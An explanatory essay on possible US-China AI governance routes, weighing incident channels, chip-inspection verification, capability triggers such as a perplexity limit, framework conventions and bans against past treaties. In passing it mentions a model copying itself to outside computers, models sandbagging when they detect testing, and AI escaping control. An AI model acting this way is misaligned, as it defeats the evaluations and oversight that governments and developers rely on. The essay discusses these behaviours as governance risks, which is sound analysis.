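| Route | What governments must agree on | What they can leave open | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings and shared tests | What counts as an incident, who answers, how to run a test | How likely a catastrophe is | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 |
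| Narrow rules on misuse | Which acts to forbid | Whether AI could escape human control | Partial test ban, 1963 |
| Tools to verify a slowdown | What to measure and who may look | Whether to slow down at all | Seismic monitoring, from 1976 |
| Triggers agreed in advance | A measurement, a threshold and a response | When AI will reach the threshold, if ever | Harvest control rules for fish |
| Framework convention | General aims and regular meetings | Every specific limit | Vienna Convention, 1985 |
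| Precautionary ban | What nobody may build, and what would lift the ban | How dangerous it would be | Central Arctic fishing, 2018 |

### Incident warnings and shared tests

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September, states had adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it came into force a month later. Scientists still disagreed about how many people low doses of radiation would kill, but states didn't need to resolve that question to agree to warn each other of accidents.

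The channel between the United States and China has the same appeal. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but the September statements did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what either side would have to report. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to report a model that copied itself to outside computers or an accident confined to one company's laboratory.

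The Chernobyl comparison also suggests how the channel could fail. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout, but no instrument detects an AI accident inside a foreign company, so a government that kept quiet might never be found out. The government might not know about the accident either. A government may also refuse a call, as China's defence ministry did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for one after shooting down a Chinese balloon.

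Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common methods would let each side interpret the other's results, much as Europe's monitoring stations let governments compare sulphur figures. But American and Soviet seismologists in 1959 reached opposite conclusions from the same records. The most useful tests are the hardest to share, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to include the difficult steps, and sharing the test could reveal them.

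### Narrow rules on misuse

Negotiators saved the test ban by leaving out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them. An AI agreement could similarly leave out loss of control and forbid only uses that the US and Chinese governments both already fear. According to The Standard, analysts said before the May summit that Xi and Trump both worried about autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

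Bessent's account of Shenzhen extends that understanding to other weapons, but he described it inconsistently. He said both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no major military operation may start without a human being involved. An officer who launches a swarm of drones and lets them choose their own targets would satisfy only the second description. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Neither could easily check whether the other was complying, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just pressed a button.

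The understanding probably requires both armies to give up little, so it was easy to reach and is weak evidence that they would accept more. Rules on cyberattacks would require both states to give up more, because both carry out such attacks. In the same interview, Bessent blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks and said an American lead was the best defence. Governments that fear the same weapon may still see each other as the problem.

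Rules on biological weapons look more promising, since terrorists with a pathogen would threaten both countries. However, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union ratified it and then ran a large secret programme. A ban on AI help with pathogens would have a further gap, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download.

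### Tools to verify a slowdown

In 1976, when no complete ban on nuclear tests was in prospect, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to design a worldwide system for detecting them. Governments that opposed a ban did not have to accept one for this work to begin. The group ran trials of its network for two decades, and when governments negotiated a full ban in the 1990s, they could build its monitoring system on that work. The 1996 treaty has still not come into force, so being able to monitor a ban was not enough to bring it into effect.

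The same could be done for AI by watching chips. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and few companies make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps records that explain every snapshot, and inspectors check the two against each other.
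3. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance of missing all of the guilty ones is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The inspector would therefore catch the run 95% of the time. The calculation applies only to declared chips, so the third part of the system matters most.

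American policy may be making it harder for inspectors to count chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. Chips from a separate Chinese industry would be harder to count than chips from a shared supply chain.

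Neither government has agreed to work on such tools, and the 2026 dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Because a snapshot of a model could expose a company's most valuable secret, governments may resist inspection, as the Soviet Union did in 1963. Verification could also fail if developers learn to train powerful models on fewer chips or spread the work over many small sites.

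### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a joint promise to take a specified action if a test gives a specified result. Fishing commissions have tried this with harvest control rules, which set next year's catch by a formula. For AI, states might agree that if any model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, every developer must stop training larger models until outside testers have approved its safeguards.

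Governments can sign such a rule while disagreeing about when the danger will arrive. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that AI reaches the threshold, H the harm it thinks a joint pause would then prevent, C the cost of pausing and m the cost of running the tests. Signing is worthwhile if:

p × (H − C) > m

Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $500 billion, C is $200 billion and m is $1 billion. A government should sign if it thinks the chance of crossing the threshold is above 1 in 300. A sceptic who puts that chance at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 60% would both sign. But a government that thinks a pause would prevent only $100 billion of harm should refuse, however likely the threshold is to be crossed. Triggers therefore let governments agree despite disputes about timing, but not when they dispute whether pausing would help.

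A promise to stop AI development when tests show that models have crossed a threshold is hardest to keep once that happens. By then everyone can see which country is ahead and would lose most by stopping, while uncertainty about this had made the promise easy to sign. The tests may also miss the threshold if models detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability. An early whaling rule failed because scientists could not agree on the estimates it needed.

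### Capability limits and perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a form of trigger that AI companies could adopt themselves. Developers would agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. They would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

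The proposal needs a number, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (in practice, one piece of a word). Before each word appears, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that did appear, then over n words:

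perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose two models read the same four words.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Model A had a perplexity of 2.8, which means its uncertainty about each word was, on average, equal to a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. Model B gave the text a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, and larger models trained on more data have predicted it better in a fairly regular way. People can take a similar test. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had them guess a text letter by letter, so a limit set relative to human ability is at least conceivable.

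Perplexity has advantages for an agreement because it is one number, it moves gradually, and developers can calculate it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. However, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

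Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it completes a task. It can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Under a perplexity limit, a company could stop improving prediction and put its effort into this kind of training. It could also let the model reason for longer, or run thousands of copies together. Some of these gains would be the kind that worries safety researchers, but they would not change the model's measured perplexity. A company could cheat more directly by choosing which version of a model to submit for the test.

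A perplexity limit could fail as the blue whale unit did, by allowing the most harmful activity as long as the total stays under the limit. Nobody has measured how danger changes as perplexity falls, whereas ozone negotiators knew how much damage each gas did. Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. A perplexity threshold might still work as a trigger for examining a model more closely, alongside direct tests of its hacking or biology abilities.

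Any measure chosen now will quickly become outdated. A workable agreement would need a body that could change the measure and the limits without a new treaty, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can for ozone-depleting substances. Someone other than the developers would also need to judge whether safeguards are adequate. So far only American companies have discussed such an agreement, so it would not restrain Chinese developers unless they or their government joined.

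### A framework convention with later protocols

The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol added them thirty months later. A framework convention on AI could likewise commit states to share research, report on their largest models and meet every year, while leaving limits to later protocols. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, already opened one convention on AI for signature in September 2024. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it does not require parties to apply it to national security, and China took no part in the talks.

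Like a framework convention, the UN dialogue has regular meetings and a scientific panel to inform them. But it has no treaty, so no state has accepted a duty to report anything or to negotiate limits. The main obstacle to going further is Kratsios's objection to any "drift". He is partly right about the history, since several environmental treaties began with general language and later became strict. A government that wants to avoid limits therefore has good reason to refuse even a harmless first step. According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

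The other problem with a framework convention is that, by the time its protocols are agreed, they might cover AI models that nobody uses any more. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of about 20 to 180 in thirty months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Other frameworks have been slower. European states took six years to move from their air pollution convention to the first sulphur cuts, and climate negotiators have yet to repeat Kyoto's binding targets.

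### A precautionary ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. This reverses the usual role of consensus, because experts would have to agree before the ban could be lifted, but not before it could begin. The call not to create mirror bacteria has the same structure.

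Bans of this kind have been easiest when nobody wanted the banned activity or had yet invested in it. No fleet fished the central Arctic, and almost no scientist now wants to make mirror bacteria. But AI companies have spent enormous sums hoping to build more capable systems, and Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". A majority of states could vote for a ban, as most of the newer members of the whaling commission did in 1982 although they had no whalers. But without the United States and China, it would bind only countries that were not close to building superintelligence.

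A ban would also need a definition that both governments accept, and the September wording has made it harder to agree on one. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An American text that banned "super intelligence" would therefore cover chatbots if read literally.

The strongest evidence that a pause is possible comes from the companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also cutting back its AI development. But a company can end a voluntary slowdown at any time, and Amodei warned at the time that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

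### Waiting, acting early and rivalry

People who want to wait for expert consensus argue that early rules could lock in the wrong target. The dispute over perplexity supports them, because a treaty signed this year might have limited something that has little to do with danger. West Germany's experience is more mixed evidence for waiting. It adopted controls out of mistaken fears for its forests, but they also reduced the sulphur that was killing fish in Scandinavia.

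Those who want to act early reply that the decisive evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Asbestos shows how much harm waiting can do, even when the damage builds up over decades. The two sides disagree mainly about whether smaller accidents will come first. If they will, governments can wait, provided that they hear about the accidents and have agreed how to respond, so warnings and agreed triggers for action make sense. If a system escaped control with no earlier sign, only rules already in force would help. Nobody yet knows which is more likely, but warnings and verification tools are cheap enough to be worth having either way.

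A third view is that more evidence would change little, because the obstacle is rivalry. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but said that competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have "professed the value of AI for global competition". Xiao is more hopeful and argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile in 1963, and they still agreed to stop the nuclear tests that both could detect.

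A small model shows that rivalry and doubt are hard to separate. Suppose that two countries can each race to build much more powerful AI or pause. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 20 and the other loses 60 by falling behind. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each country that races adds a chance, q, of a catastrophe in which both countries lose 1,000, so racing adds 1,000 × q to its own expected losses.

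| Chance of catastrophe each racer adds | Expected cost to the racer | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Race | Race |
| 4% | 40 | Pause | Race |
| 8% | 80 | Pause | Pause |

At a 1% risk, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma: each races, although both would be better off if neither did. At 8%, each would pause even if the other did not. In between, each wants to pause only if it is sure that the other will, so inspections are most useful in that range. The figures are invented, and real governments also think about prestige, elections and what their companies want. But the model suggests that rivalry blocks agreement partly because leaders think the danger is small. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

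Better evidence could therefore matter even between rivals, if it moved both governments out of the top row. In the middle row, better evidence would not be enough, because each government must also be able to see what the other is doing. The September and November announcements provide for warnings and talks, but neither government has offered to let the other inspect its data centres.
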